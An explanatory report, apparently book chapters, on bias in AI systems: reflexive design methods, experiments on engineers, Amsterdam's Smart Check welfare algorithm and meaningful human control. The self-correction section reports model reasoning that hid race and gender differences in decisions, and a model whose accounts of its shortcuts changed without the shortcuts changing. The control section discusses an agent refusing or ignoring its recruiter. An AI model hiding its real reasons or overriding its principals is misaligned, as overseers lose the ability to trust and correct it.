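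Arriagada-Bruneau and colleagues also identify a "professional bias", meaning habits of thought that come with a trade. The developers had looked for the model with the best accuracy score. One developer admitted never having asked how the best score would help.

The sessions changed the developers' awareness. One developer now thought that health staff should have a way to report errors, which the team had not considered. But the model was already finished and not yet in use, and nobody measured its performance for different groups of patients before or after the sessions. The inventors of the method also acted as the prompters and judged the results, and the developers had been concerned about ethics from the start. Even so, the sessions produced a list of specific decisions that someone could check, which most positionality statements lack. For example, the team could retrain the model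 with shorter notes included and see whether it read dental referrals better.

### Training a model on one's own prejudices

In reflexive data curation, a designer teaches an AI model their own assumptions and then studies its output. *Reflexive Data Curation* (Arzberger, Lupetti and Giaccardi, 2024) describes three experiments by Arzberger, a designer. She set out to make children's toys that were neither masculine nor feminine, and to find out what she took those words to mean.

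For the first toy, a cross between a robot and a doll, she collected pictures of toys, household tools, buildings and art. She quickly labelled each picture "masculine" or "feminine" and trained a simple image classifier on them. The classifier then gave each of her sketches a percentage for both labels, and she kept redrawing in the hope of reaching 50–50. One sketch, with a masculine body and a feminine head, scored 34 per cent masculine and 66 per cent feminine.

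The other two toys involved a generative AI model, which produces new images resembling the ones it has learned from. Arzberger trained it on pictures of plush dinosaurs, chosen for their masculine look, and plush unicorns, chosen for their feminine look. She then had it generate a series of images that changed gradually from one animal to the other. Many of the creatures in the middle had no obvious gender. She sketched several toys inspired by these images and made the one that seemed to her the best mixture of the two animals. The third toy combined a drill with a hairdryer.

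Arzberger was surprised at how easily she had assigned a gender to buildings and abstract art. She once added red fabric to a toy to make it less masculine, and later realised that she might have used red on a car to suggest masculinity. She and her colleagues derive three tactics from such moments: confronting one's own labels, looking at one's judgements from the outside, and paying attention when a result clashes with expectations.

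This is a detailed account of how one person's awareness changed, and she also reported the results. The percentages do not measure how biased she was, because the classifier had been trained on other people's pictures before it was given hers. A 50–50 score would not show that anyone else found the toy ambiguous. Arzberger and colleagues acknowledge that other people may see the toys differently, and that an ordinary design process might have led to similar ones.

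The recruiting company could adapt the idea and get a firmer result. Each manager could rate 200 old applications, and the developers could train a small model on each manager's ratings. They could then remove the career gap from some new applications and measure how much the predicted rating rose. If it did rise, a manager who sincerely denied any prejudice against career gaps would have to explain why.

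### Three questions at six stages

QUINTA is a set of questions for people who work with data. Boyd (2025) bases it on intersectionality, the idea that people who belong to several disadvantaged groups can face problems that others miss when they look at one group at a time. For example, a study of women and a study of Black people may both overlook Black women.

Researchers ask who is included in the data, how the methods embed or amplify inequality, and what their own relationship to the data is. They ask these questions at each of six stages: designing the study, collecting the data, cleaning them, exploring them, building a model and interpreting the results. The wording changes with the stage. During cleaning, for example, researchers ask whom they are silencing, why, and how they could fix it.

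Boyd illustrates the questions with her own study of #MeToo, the online movement against sexual violence. The activist Tarana Burke began using the phrase "me too" in 2006 to support women of colour, but the hashtag became famous after a tweet by the actor Alyssa Milano in 2017. Many later studies focused on Milano and other well-known white women. Boyd instead started by collecting tweets from both Burke's and Milano's accounts, then added the people they mentioned who had used the hashtag, then the people those people mentioned, and so on.

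She analysed the resulting network of hashtags in two ways. The conventional analysis removed rarely used hashtags and mostly showed the discussion already familiar from the news. The reflexive analysis removed #metoo itself, which had overshadowed everything else. This made smaller communities visible through hashtags such as #metooqueer, #metoomuslim and #metoodisabled.

In this case the questions changed the work as well as the researcher's awareness. But the result followed from the method, since removing the most common hashtag makes rarer ones easier to see, regardless of who does it or why. Boyd applied the questions only to her own research, which did not involve a system that makes decisions about people. She also acknowledges that they did not fix everything. She kept only tweets in English, knowing that this excluded many East Asian users in particular, and Indigenous communities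 in the United States were missing altogether. Boyd warns that QUINTA could become a "fig leaf" if people use it without real engagement.

### An experiment on 400 engineers

None of the four methods has been tested in a trial comparing the bias of systems built by developers who use it and developers who don't. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell’Acqua and colleagues, 2020) came closest, with a randomised experiment on simpler interventions. About 400 engineers each wrote a program to predict people's scores on a maths test from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. The programs then made predictions for 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew. Most of the engineers were taking a machine-learning course at a large research university, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers with almost four years' experience on average.

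The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups. The biased data came from an unrepresentative selection of people, as real training data often do.

| Training data | Help with bias | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative | None | Much less bias, and engineers worked longer |
| Biased | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but mainly through lower variance |
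| Biased | The reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting unrepresentative data | Less bias among engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it |

Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers, who worked more hours and responded more to incentives when their data were good. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that an extra hour of work achieves more with better data, so people are more willing to do it.

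The result for the reminder depends on the difference between bias and variance. Bias, in the statistical sense, is how far predictions are from the truth on average, and variance is how much they differ from one another. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. Suppose a woman would score 270 on the test, and three engineers' programs predict 230, 250 and 270. The average prediction is 250, so the bias is −20. The average squared error is about 667. After a reminder, three other engineers work more carefully, and their programs predict 245, 250 and 255. The average squared error falls to about 417, but the programs still underestimate her by 20 points on average.

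Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias. But most people who received it didn't follow the advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The comparison between those who understood the guide and those who didn't is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment. The researchers chose at random who received the guide, but they couldn't control who understood it, and those who did may simply have been better engineers.

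Cowgill and colleagues also checked whether some groups of engineers wrote fairer programs. They changed only the gender of a person in the data and compared the two predictions. They found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers wrote less biased code. This is good reason to doubt that hiring different programmers will fix the problem by itself. But it doesn't rule out smaller differences, since about 116 of the engineers (29 per cent) were women and about 20 (5 per cent) were Black or Latino.

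Diversity also helped because engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, especially if they were men. Averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's therefore cancelled out more error than averaging those of two men's programs. If two programs' errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. In a hypothetical example, averaging would remove 10 per cent of the variance if the correlation were 0.8, but 40 per cent if it were 0.2. Averaging doesn't remove an error that every program shares, however. If biased data lead every program to underestimate women by 20 points, the average will also underestimate them by 20 points.

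The experiment provides little evidence about reflexive practice in the full sense, because reading a reminder is a much weaker exercise than three hours of questioning by outsiders. The engineers also had to use the data they received, whereas a real team that recognised a problem could try to get better data, which was the source of most of the benefit. The engineers built small prediction programs from tables of data in or before 2020, but many developers now adapt large language models whose training data they have never seen.

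In a later study, *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd (not the Boyd who devised QUINTA) gave 23 engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Eleven of them also had a datasheet, a document that explains how a dataset was created and what it contains. They raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the other twelve. Information about the data thus seems to help people see a problem, but the sample was small, and noticing is only the first step. The study did not measure what the engineers built.

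### Do designers' assumptions shape systems?

The case for reflexive practice rests on three premises:

- Designers' assumptions shape the systems they build.
- Designers can detect those assumptions.
- Once they detect them, they change the system for the better.

If any of these premises fails, reflection will not reduce bias. Partial losses at each step also add up. If the recruiting agent contains ten mistaken assumptions, and the developers detect five and act on two of those, eight remain, even though the first premise was entirely true and the team made a sincere effort.

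The finding that biased data cause most of the bias does not necessarily count against the first premise, because Cowgill and colleagues supplied the data themselves. Their experiment therefore separates writing the code from choosing the data, while in most projects the developers or their employer do both. The hospital software, for example, went wrong because somebody chose to predict cost instead of need.

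The premise is much weaker if "assumptions" means private prejudice. Engineers with low implicit bias did not write fairer programs, and the Chilean team does not seem to have been prejudiced against dental patients. They adopted their rule about 100 characters for convenience. Asking developers to search themselves for prejudice may therefore miss the cause of the bias. Questions about ordinary working decisions, such as why the team dropped certain records or chose a certain target, are more likely to find it.

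Some bias has causes other than people's assumptions. Six of the 29 Chilean health services supplied no data, and the law allowed them to refuse if the request would take too much time. Reflection may help a team recognise such a gap and warn users about it, but it cannot supply the missing data. Arriagada-Bruneau and colleagues make the same point by mapping material shortages alongside people's decisions.

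### Can people see their own assumptions?

Psychologists have found that people recognise bias in others much more readily than in themselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). They described several common biases to students, who rated themselves as less susceptible than the average American. In another study, people who had rated themselves as better than average then read that people tend to do this. Most still insisted that their own ratings had been accurate or too modest.

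Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from the bias blind spot. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that people who did better on tests of cognitive ability had, if anything, a slightly larger blind spot.

Pronin and Matthew Kugler (2007) found a likely reason. People judge others by what they do, but judge themselves by looking inward for a biased motive. Many biases leave no conscious trace, so people find nothing and conclude that they were fair. This is a problem for any method that consists of asking oneself questions. A manager who searches their memory for hostility to women with career gaps may honestly find none.

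*Positionality and Its Problems*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, argues that credible positionality statements are impossible in principle, because a researcher's account of their own standpoint comes from that same standpoint and will therefore omit its blind spots.

That conclusion is too strong. Arzberger did notice something about her use of red, and the Chilean developers did notice their rule about short notes. But both had more than introspection to go on. Arzberger had a record of her own labels and a classifier trained on them, and outsiders asked the developers about decisions they had already made. This fits Pronin and Kugler's explanation, because a record of what someone did lets them judge themselves as they would judge another person. Pronin and Kugler also found that people who had first learned how unreliable introspection is no longer claimed to be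 less biased than others.

The second premise is therefore plausible when people examine evidence of their behaviour with someone who doesn't share their habits, but doubtful when they only look inward. How much they still miss is unknown, because these studies list what people found, with no independent list for comparison. A company could create such a list by asking outside auditors to look separately for questionable assumptions. If the auditors found ten and the developers had found only three of those, the company would know how far to trust its own reflection.

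### Does noticing a bias lead to change?

Training in implicit bias is the best-studied attempt to change behaviour through awareness, and the results are mostly disappointing. Patrick Forscher, Calvin Lai and colleagues combined 492 studies with more than 87,000 participants in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (2019). Some procedures changed people's scores on tests of implicit bias, usually slightly, but the researchers found little evidence that this changed their behaviour. Taking an implicit association test beforehand also did not clearly protect people against a biased AI in the Washington hiring experiment.

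A trial with university departments gives more hope. Patricia Devine and colleagues (2017) randomly chose half of 92 science, medicine and engineering departments at the University of Wisconsin–Madison for a workshop that treated gender bias as a habit. Staff learned about bias and practised strategies for breaking the habit. Over the next two years, women's share of new hires rose by an estimated 18 percentage points in those departments and stayed about the same in the rest. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a university makes few appointments in two years, so the true effect could be much smaller or even zero. But the trial measured real hiring decisions, and the workshop gave whole departments specific strategies to use.

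Developers also need to know what to do and have time to do it. Most of the engineers with the technical guide didn't follow it, even though it was short, free of jargon and relevant to a graded task. Developers who are committed to the right principles may still fail to apply them fully. *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines* (Turcios, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined three projects that explicitly set out to use intersectionality in machine learning. All three followed the theory in some respects but had gaps between its principles and how they applied them.

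Awareness of bias can also prompt the wrong change. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) showed business decision-makers randomly chosen arguments about AI and fairness. Those who read that algorithmic bias is inescapable tended to abandon the AI for human review, even when the AI reduced gender and racial disparities and engineers could have improved it further. Arguments that compared the AI with the existing process had the opposite effect. A developer who has just discovered how many assumptions a system contains could make the same mistake, unless someone also examines the assumptions in the alternative.

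The recruiting company's team will probably find it easier to notice a bias than to act on it. The team may agree that the score for career gaps is unfair, then leave it in place because the client wants the agent by Friday. The company could require the team to record each assumption it finds, the change it will make, the person responsible and the test that will show whether the change worked. For career gaps, the team could rerun the ranking with the gaps removed. The company would then have a measurement of the system as well as the team's discussion of its own assumptions.

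### Who takes part

Positionality statements attract the most criticism because they are the easiest part of reflexive practice to require and to fake. *Positionality and Its Problems* raises two objections besides circularity. The first is that science reduces bias through a collective search for truth, which doesn't depend on individual scholars' biographies. The second is that asking scholars to disclose personal information undermines practices that keep research impartial. FAccT's submission rule partly answers the second objection, since anonymous reviewers never see the statement.

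In *Positionality statements are relevant for all research*, Pownall and Cordoba defend the statements for both quantitative and qualitative work, but grant that people often reduce them to checklists. Turcios and colleagues regard a statement as only one part of a larger process. On this view, the critics have objected to the statements rather than to reflexivity itself, which a group is supposed to practice throughout a project. Reflexivity is meant to change who has a say in the decisions as well as what the usual decision-makers think.

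Both sides expect groups to correct bias better than individuals can, though they understate this agreement. They differ over who belongs in the group. *Positionality and Its Problems* relies on other researchers, who can find mistakes if authors are open about their methods. This is reasonable for published science but works less well for the recruiting agent, because its developer keeps the data and code private, so other researchers cannot check them.

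A weakness of the defenders' reply is that the methods described above hardly put it into practice. No patient took part in the Chilean sessions. Arzberger worked alone before discussing the results with two colleagues. Boyd designed QUINTA for researchers working without the affected community, reasoning that a team may lack the resources to involve it. The evidence therefore concerns designers reflecting alone or with other experts, and it can't show what would happen if the people affected had some power, as when Amsterdam consulted benefit recipients about a welfare algorithm.

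A wider group would probably find more bias. Applicants who have had a career break are less likely to share the developers' professional habits and, if the pattern in the engineers' errors extends to people's judgements, less likely to make the same mistakes. But if the group can only give advice, the company may not act on what it finds. The company would have to let the group block a criterion, or at least require the developers to explain in writing why they kept one that the group rejected. Because this can delay the product, a company under pressure has a motive to publish a statement instead.

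### Can a model do the reflecting?

A language model can criticise its own answer and write a better one, which researchers call self-correction. The recruiting agent could rank the applications, check its reasons for signs of unfairness, and then rank the applications again. It would do this for all 400 applicants without fatigue and at very little cost.

Early results were encouraging. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) that large enough models gave less stereotyped answers when the researchers told them to avoid bias. The tests were mostly short questions in which the risk of a stereotype was fairly obvious.

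Bias has proved harder to reduce in hiring. Karvonen and Marks found in 2025 that such instructions failed in realistic hiring prompts. They also read the reasoning that models wrote before deciding, and found no sign in it that the decisions differed by race and gender, although they did. A model asked to review that text for bias would find nothing wrong, much like a manager who checks their own motives for hostility and finds none. Keita and colleagues' mixed results with the fair-minded expert role are no more reassuring.

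Training a model to give better accounts of itself also risks changing only the accounts. Google reported in October 2026 that a penalty accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning changed what the model said about its shortcuts. The report did not show that the model took fewer shortcuts.

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model's internal calculations instead of its written instructions. They found the patterns that represented race and gender and neutralised them while the model was deciding. The remaining differences in interview rates were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Engineers make this repair, and it involves no reflection by the model. It also requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a model over the internet doesn't have, and someone must first decide which characteristics to neutralise. Career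 gaps could still act as a proxy for gender.

Models may be more useful for suggesting what to check for bias than for judging their own bias. The company could ask a model which groups each criterion on the list might disadvantage, or have it write hundreds of pairs of applications that differ in a single detail. People could then run the pairs through the recruiting agent and compare the scores. A model from the same developer, or one trained on similar text, may well overlook the same things as the agent, so the company should not rely on its suggestions alone. But the result of each comparison would depend on how the agent ranked the two applications, not on a model's description of its own fairness.

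## What happened when Amsterdam tried to build a fair welfare algorithm?

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, an algorithm that scored applications for welfare benefits and flagged some for investigation by a city employee. The city tested it for bias, corrected some of what it found, and consulted outside experts and welfare recipients. When the city tried Smart Check on real applications, it found new differences between groups and abandoned the project. The developers had years to work and a strong reason to avoid discrimination, so the case is a test of careful practice under good conditions.

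### The childcare benefits scandal

That reason was a national scandal over childcare benefits. Over six years, the Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into poverty. In 2019 it emerged that officials had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles, and in 2021 the government resigned, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Amnesty International (2023) calls the algorithm discriminatory and says it contributed to the scandal.

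Other Dutch systems had also failed. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, describes a 2020 ruling by a court in The Hague that SyRI, a national system for identifying possible welfare fraud, was unlawful. Amsterdam itself had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

The city's procedures without an algorithm were also intrusive. Until 2007, its policy was to visit every applicant at home. Later, caseworkers flagged applications that looked suspicious, and investigators could ask for bank statements, summon the applicants or visit them unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

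The city wanted Smart Check to take over caseworkers' first screening so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It also hoped to keep people out of debt, because anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess, as Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains. One internal document projected that the system would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

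### An explainable model

Smart Check used 15 data points, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It turned them into a risk score and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates a score by adding up separate contributions from the data points, so an employee could see, for example, that the number of addresses had raised someone's score. But the explanation for a single flag could not show whether the model flagged some groups more often than others.

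A flagged application was not automatically rejected. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system, lists three human steps. One employee checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third, from another department, made the final decision. Staff also received training and written instructions to guard against automation bias.

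### The first bias tests

The city had to choose among measures of fairness that can conflict. It chose to compare the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' methodology article, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, shows how much this choice mattered. The table gives the article's figures for the first version of the model.

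| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The figures imply that city staff had labelled about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data as needing investigation, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

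The city's measure also has a weakness. If the model had wrongly flagged 14 per cent of each group in these data, it would have passed the city's test while flagging about 35 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating and 26 per cent of the Dutch ones. The weakness matters less in ordinary use, where most applicants of any nationality don't need investigating.

To test the model in more realistic conditions, the city ran it on applications received between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The rate of wrongful flags was 30 per cent higher for people without Dutch citizenship than for those with it, and almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent higher for men than for women.

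The city ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Lighthouse Reports judged that, overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

### Reweighting the past

The team would have had to cancel the project if it could not correct the bias, so it changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the training data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and staff judged that 40 of the first group and 60 of the second needed investigating. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as about 0.83, both totals come to 50. The remaining 60 Western applicants count as about 0.83 each and the remaining 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25, so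 their totals also come to 50. Nationality then no longer predicts the outcome in the weighted data, and the model is less likely to penalise characteristics associated with nationality.

After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants in the city's test data at almost the same rate. Internal tests suggested that it was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

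But the city corrected only for nationality. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened this gap. A city spokesperson later said the bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

### What the experts and welfare recipients said

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Hans de Zwart, an adviser to the city and former director of the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, did not approve of it. He warned that reweighting by nationality would not ensure fairness to smaller groups within each nationality category, such as women with a migration background, and that the city would find such biases hard to detect.

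The Participation Council had objected even earlier. It had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. The city first presented the plan to the council in late 2021. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. The developers responded to the council's criticism by using fewer variables and removing age.

In March 2022 the council still opposed the project, writing that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He may be right, but that does not address the council's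 argument about proportionality.

Welfare recipients therefore influenced which data the model used, but not whether the city used a model. The elected city council also had little say, since its members learned of the project only in March 2023, when the pilot was about to begin. The city's own *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* (openresearch.amsterdam) presents Smart Check as an example of valuable citizen input and acknowledges that some decisions will not follow it.

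The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam (2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check.

### The pilot

The pilot lasted between three and five months in 2023, depending on the account, and Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The pattern of errors changed again:

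| | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More wrongful flags for Dutch applicants | More for women |
| First model | 30% higher rate for non-Dutch applicants | 14% higher rate for men |
| Reweighted model, on test data | Western and non-Western about equal | No attempt at correction |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Higher rate for Dutch applicants | 22% higher rate for women |

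Smart Check also failed at its main task. It led to more investigations instead of fewer and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The caseworkers' results are from before the pilot because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced their screening during it.

The city's account, on its research website openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It says that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive, but it gives no performance figures. Lighthouse Reports' account is more detailed, but it also depends on the city, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The journalists sent the city their tests and received only totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, although the journalists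 saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

"Inconclusive" fairly describes some of the evidence on bias. If 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men and 146 of the women, the rate would be 22 per cent higher for women. But a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in twelve even if the model treated men and women alike. A pilot of this size could raise serious doubts about Smart Check without settling them. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

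### Why the correction did not last

Part of the problem was that the training data did not resemble ordinary applicants. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the beneficiary population. Suppose the true rates were 50 and 7 per cent and the two groups were otherwise alike. A score that meant a 56 per cent chance of a problem in the training data would then mean only about a 9 per cent chance in practice, so a threshold of 0.56 would flag far too many people.

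Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but found the reversal in the direction of bias harder to explain. The weights balanced Western and non-Western applicants in one set of past cases, which didn't guarantee the same balance among people who applied in 2023. The correction may have gone too far for these new applicants, or chance may have played a part, but the totals don't show which.

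Reweighting also left the labels unchanged. If staff had been quicker to see a problem in one group's paperwork, the model could still learn that bias from their judgements. The tests relied on similar judgements, because the city counted a flag as wrong when its own employees found nothing that needed investigating. If those employees looked harder at some applicants than at others, the measured error rates would be biased too.

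### What the investigators could correct

The employees who received the flagged applications could correct individual mistakes, so in this respect their control was more than nominal. The first employee to handle a case could drop it before anyone investigated, and the last could still grant the benefit after an investigation. But granting the benefit could not undo the intrusion once an investigator had gone through an applicant's bank statements or visited their home.

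Investigators examined one file at a time, so they could not see differences between groups. An investigator who cleared a woman's application corrected one error but would not know that the model made such errors more often with women. The city found this pattern only by adding up the results. Investigators also did not normally see applications that the model had not flagged, though the employees who handled those could still refer them to investigators.

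Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. De Zwart had recommended this earlier in the month, arguing that the system risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. The following April, council members agreed with Groot Wassink's decision.

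### Did the process work?

Viewed favourably, the process worked. The city tested Smart Check on a limited number of people, published a description of it, and stopped when it could not rule out discrimination. The childcare benefits system, by contrast, harmed tens of thousands of families before the government acted. De Koning says Amsterdam set out to see whether the system would work, without assuming it had to.

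Amsterdam stopped the project 20 months after the Participation Council had told it to, and in the meantime it exposed real applicants to the system. It had assured the public in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalled a colleague suggesting that the city could instead have hired people to have more personal contact with residents.

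Some of the staff wanted about another year to test and refine the method. Their case is strongest on the threshold, which had a known fault that the city could have fixed easily by raising it. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but not necessarily the gaps between groups. To find out whether it narrowed those gaps, the city would have needed a larger trial in which caseworkers screened the same applications independently.

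Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who studied fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, also thinks such systems should be possible in some cases "if you really do it right". She adds in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article from a Dutch university, that doing it right may cost so much that the money would be better spent on preventing fraud in the first place.

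*Hoe 'algoprudentie' kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024) argues that choices about variables and measures of fairness are also choices between values, and that general principles of Dutch administrative law are too open-ended to settle them. It proposes that groups of experts and other interested parties publish reasoned opinions on particular cases, including ones like Smart Check, so that later projects can build on them.

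De Zwart and the Participation Council concluded, more radically, that cities should not score welfare applicants at all. De Zwart objects to judging people by data on past behaviour, and asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied. Amnesty International adds that such systems are almost impossible to develop without bias. On its own, that argument would also rule out Amsterdam's caseworkers, who were biased too. The council's argument about proportion is stronger, because even an unbiased system might be too intrusive if very few applicants commit fraud.

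A single case cannot decide between these lessons. Smart Check shows that following the recommended steps does not guarantee a fair system, but it can't show how often those steps fail or whether the system would have been worse without them. *Applied and Filtered* notes that independent evaluations of systems used by public bodies remain scarce, so there are few other cases to compare it with.

Abandoning Smart Check did not remove bias from the city's decisions. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, points out that the city chose to go back to caseworkers whose decisions its own tests had found biased. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminated, and says her group had always argued this.

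Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a draft letter to the city council from 2024, lists the safeguards for these human decisions. A second employee checks each one, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city does not ask about applicants' religion or origin. But the second employee may share the first one's biases, and the lack of data on origin makes some kinds of bias harder to measure. The city also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center article.

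## Can more human control make bias worse?

When Amsterdam ended Smart Check, it returned the first screening to caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own tests had found biased. Human control can also bring bias back while the software is still in use, because a system that reliably does what its users want will also reproduce their prejudices.

### How a well-controlled system can discriminate

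The argument has three steps:

1. A system is under meaningful human control if it responds to the reasons of the people in charge and someone who understands it answers for what it does.
2. The people in charge may have prejudiced reasons.
3. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control and still discriminate.

Suppose the recruiter tells the agent to favour applicants "like our current team". Nobody on the team has a career gap, so the agent rejects everyone who has one. Among the 400 applicants, 20 of the 200 men and 80 of the 200 women have gaps, which leaves 180 men and 120 women. The agent keeps one in three of them, or 60 men and 40 women, which fails the four-fifths rule.

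The recruiter controls this agent by every practical test. The recruiter wrote the instruction, reads the log, can stop the agent or change the brief, and is accountable for the shortlist. Better control produces more discrimination here, because an agent that ignored the instruction and kept a quarter of each group would have chosen 50 men and 50 women.

The recruiter may have nothing against women. "Like our current team" could mean people who stay calm with angry customers, and the recruiter may never have noticed that nobody on the team has taken a career break. In that case, control is incomplete because the recruiter doesn't understand what the instruction does, and the company can fix this by showing them its effect. It's harder to find any fault in the control when a recruiter learns about the effect and keeps the instruction anyway.

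### Do only good reasons count?

Defenders of the tracking condition can reject the first step. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons, and resemblance to the current team is not a moral reason to interview someone. On this reading, the agent that obeys the recruiter fails the condition, and a system that discriminates is never fully under meaningful human control.

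The reply is partly convincing because it explains why obedience alone is not enough, and it fits the recruiter, an employee whose company and legislature have both forbidden discrimination. But software has no direct access to moral truth, so someone has to decide which reasons qualify and build that decision into the software.

Suppose the developer makes the agent refuse any instruction that lowers women's selection rate without a good job-related reason. The recruiter then asks for people who can work until ten at night, because that is when most customers call. Fewer women than men among the applicants can do so. The developer's rule determines whether the agent accepts the request as a real need of the job or refuses it as a cover for prejudice, even though the recruiter may know far more about the job. If the agent refuses, it is no longer following the person in charge of it, whether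 or not refusing is right.

In an extreme case, an agent might always rank applicants fairly and ignore every attempt to redirect it. It would respond perfectly to the right reasons, yet it would be odd to say that the recruiter controlled it. The developer might still be responsible for its behavior, so the tracing condition could also hold.

One compromise is to rank the reasons that count, with legal requirements above the company's reasons and the company's above the recruiter's. This works where the law is clear, but it doesn't help much where the law permits several standards of fairness, or where the company's managers share the recruiter's prejudice and no regulator is checking.

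It seems better to ask separately whether people can direct, correct and answer for a system, and whether what they direct it to do is fair. A company could then not offer proof of control as proof of fairness. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) find three hopes behind human oversight in European law: that people will reduce bias, that someone will be accountable, and that decisions will be made with empathy. The obedient recruiting agent keeps someone accountable but undermines the hope of reducing bias, since a court could hold the recruiter responsible for discrimination that the recruiter's own control made possible.

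### Judges who depart from risk scores

American courts provide some of the best evidence on how people use discretion, because many judges receive a computed risk score, make the final decision and leave a record of it. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compares one tool's advice with judges' decisions at 251,917 first court hearings from 2021 to 2023. The tool predicts whether people will return to court, and New York judges may set bail only to make sure that they do. It recommended releasing 87 per cent of Black people and 85 per cent of white people without bail or supervision.

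The judges' decisions were much less even. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release, judges granted it to 26 per cent of Black people, 32 per cent of Hispanic people and 43 per cent of white people. The 17-percentage-point gap between Black and white people shrank to 9 points when the researchers adjusted for other differences between the cases. Judges gave extra weight to earlier convictions and unstable housing, which the tool had already counted.

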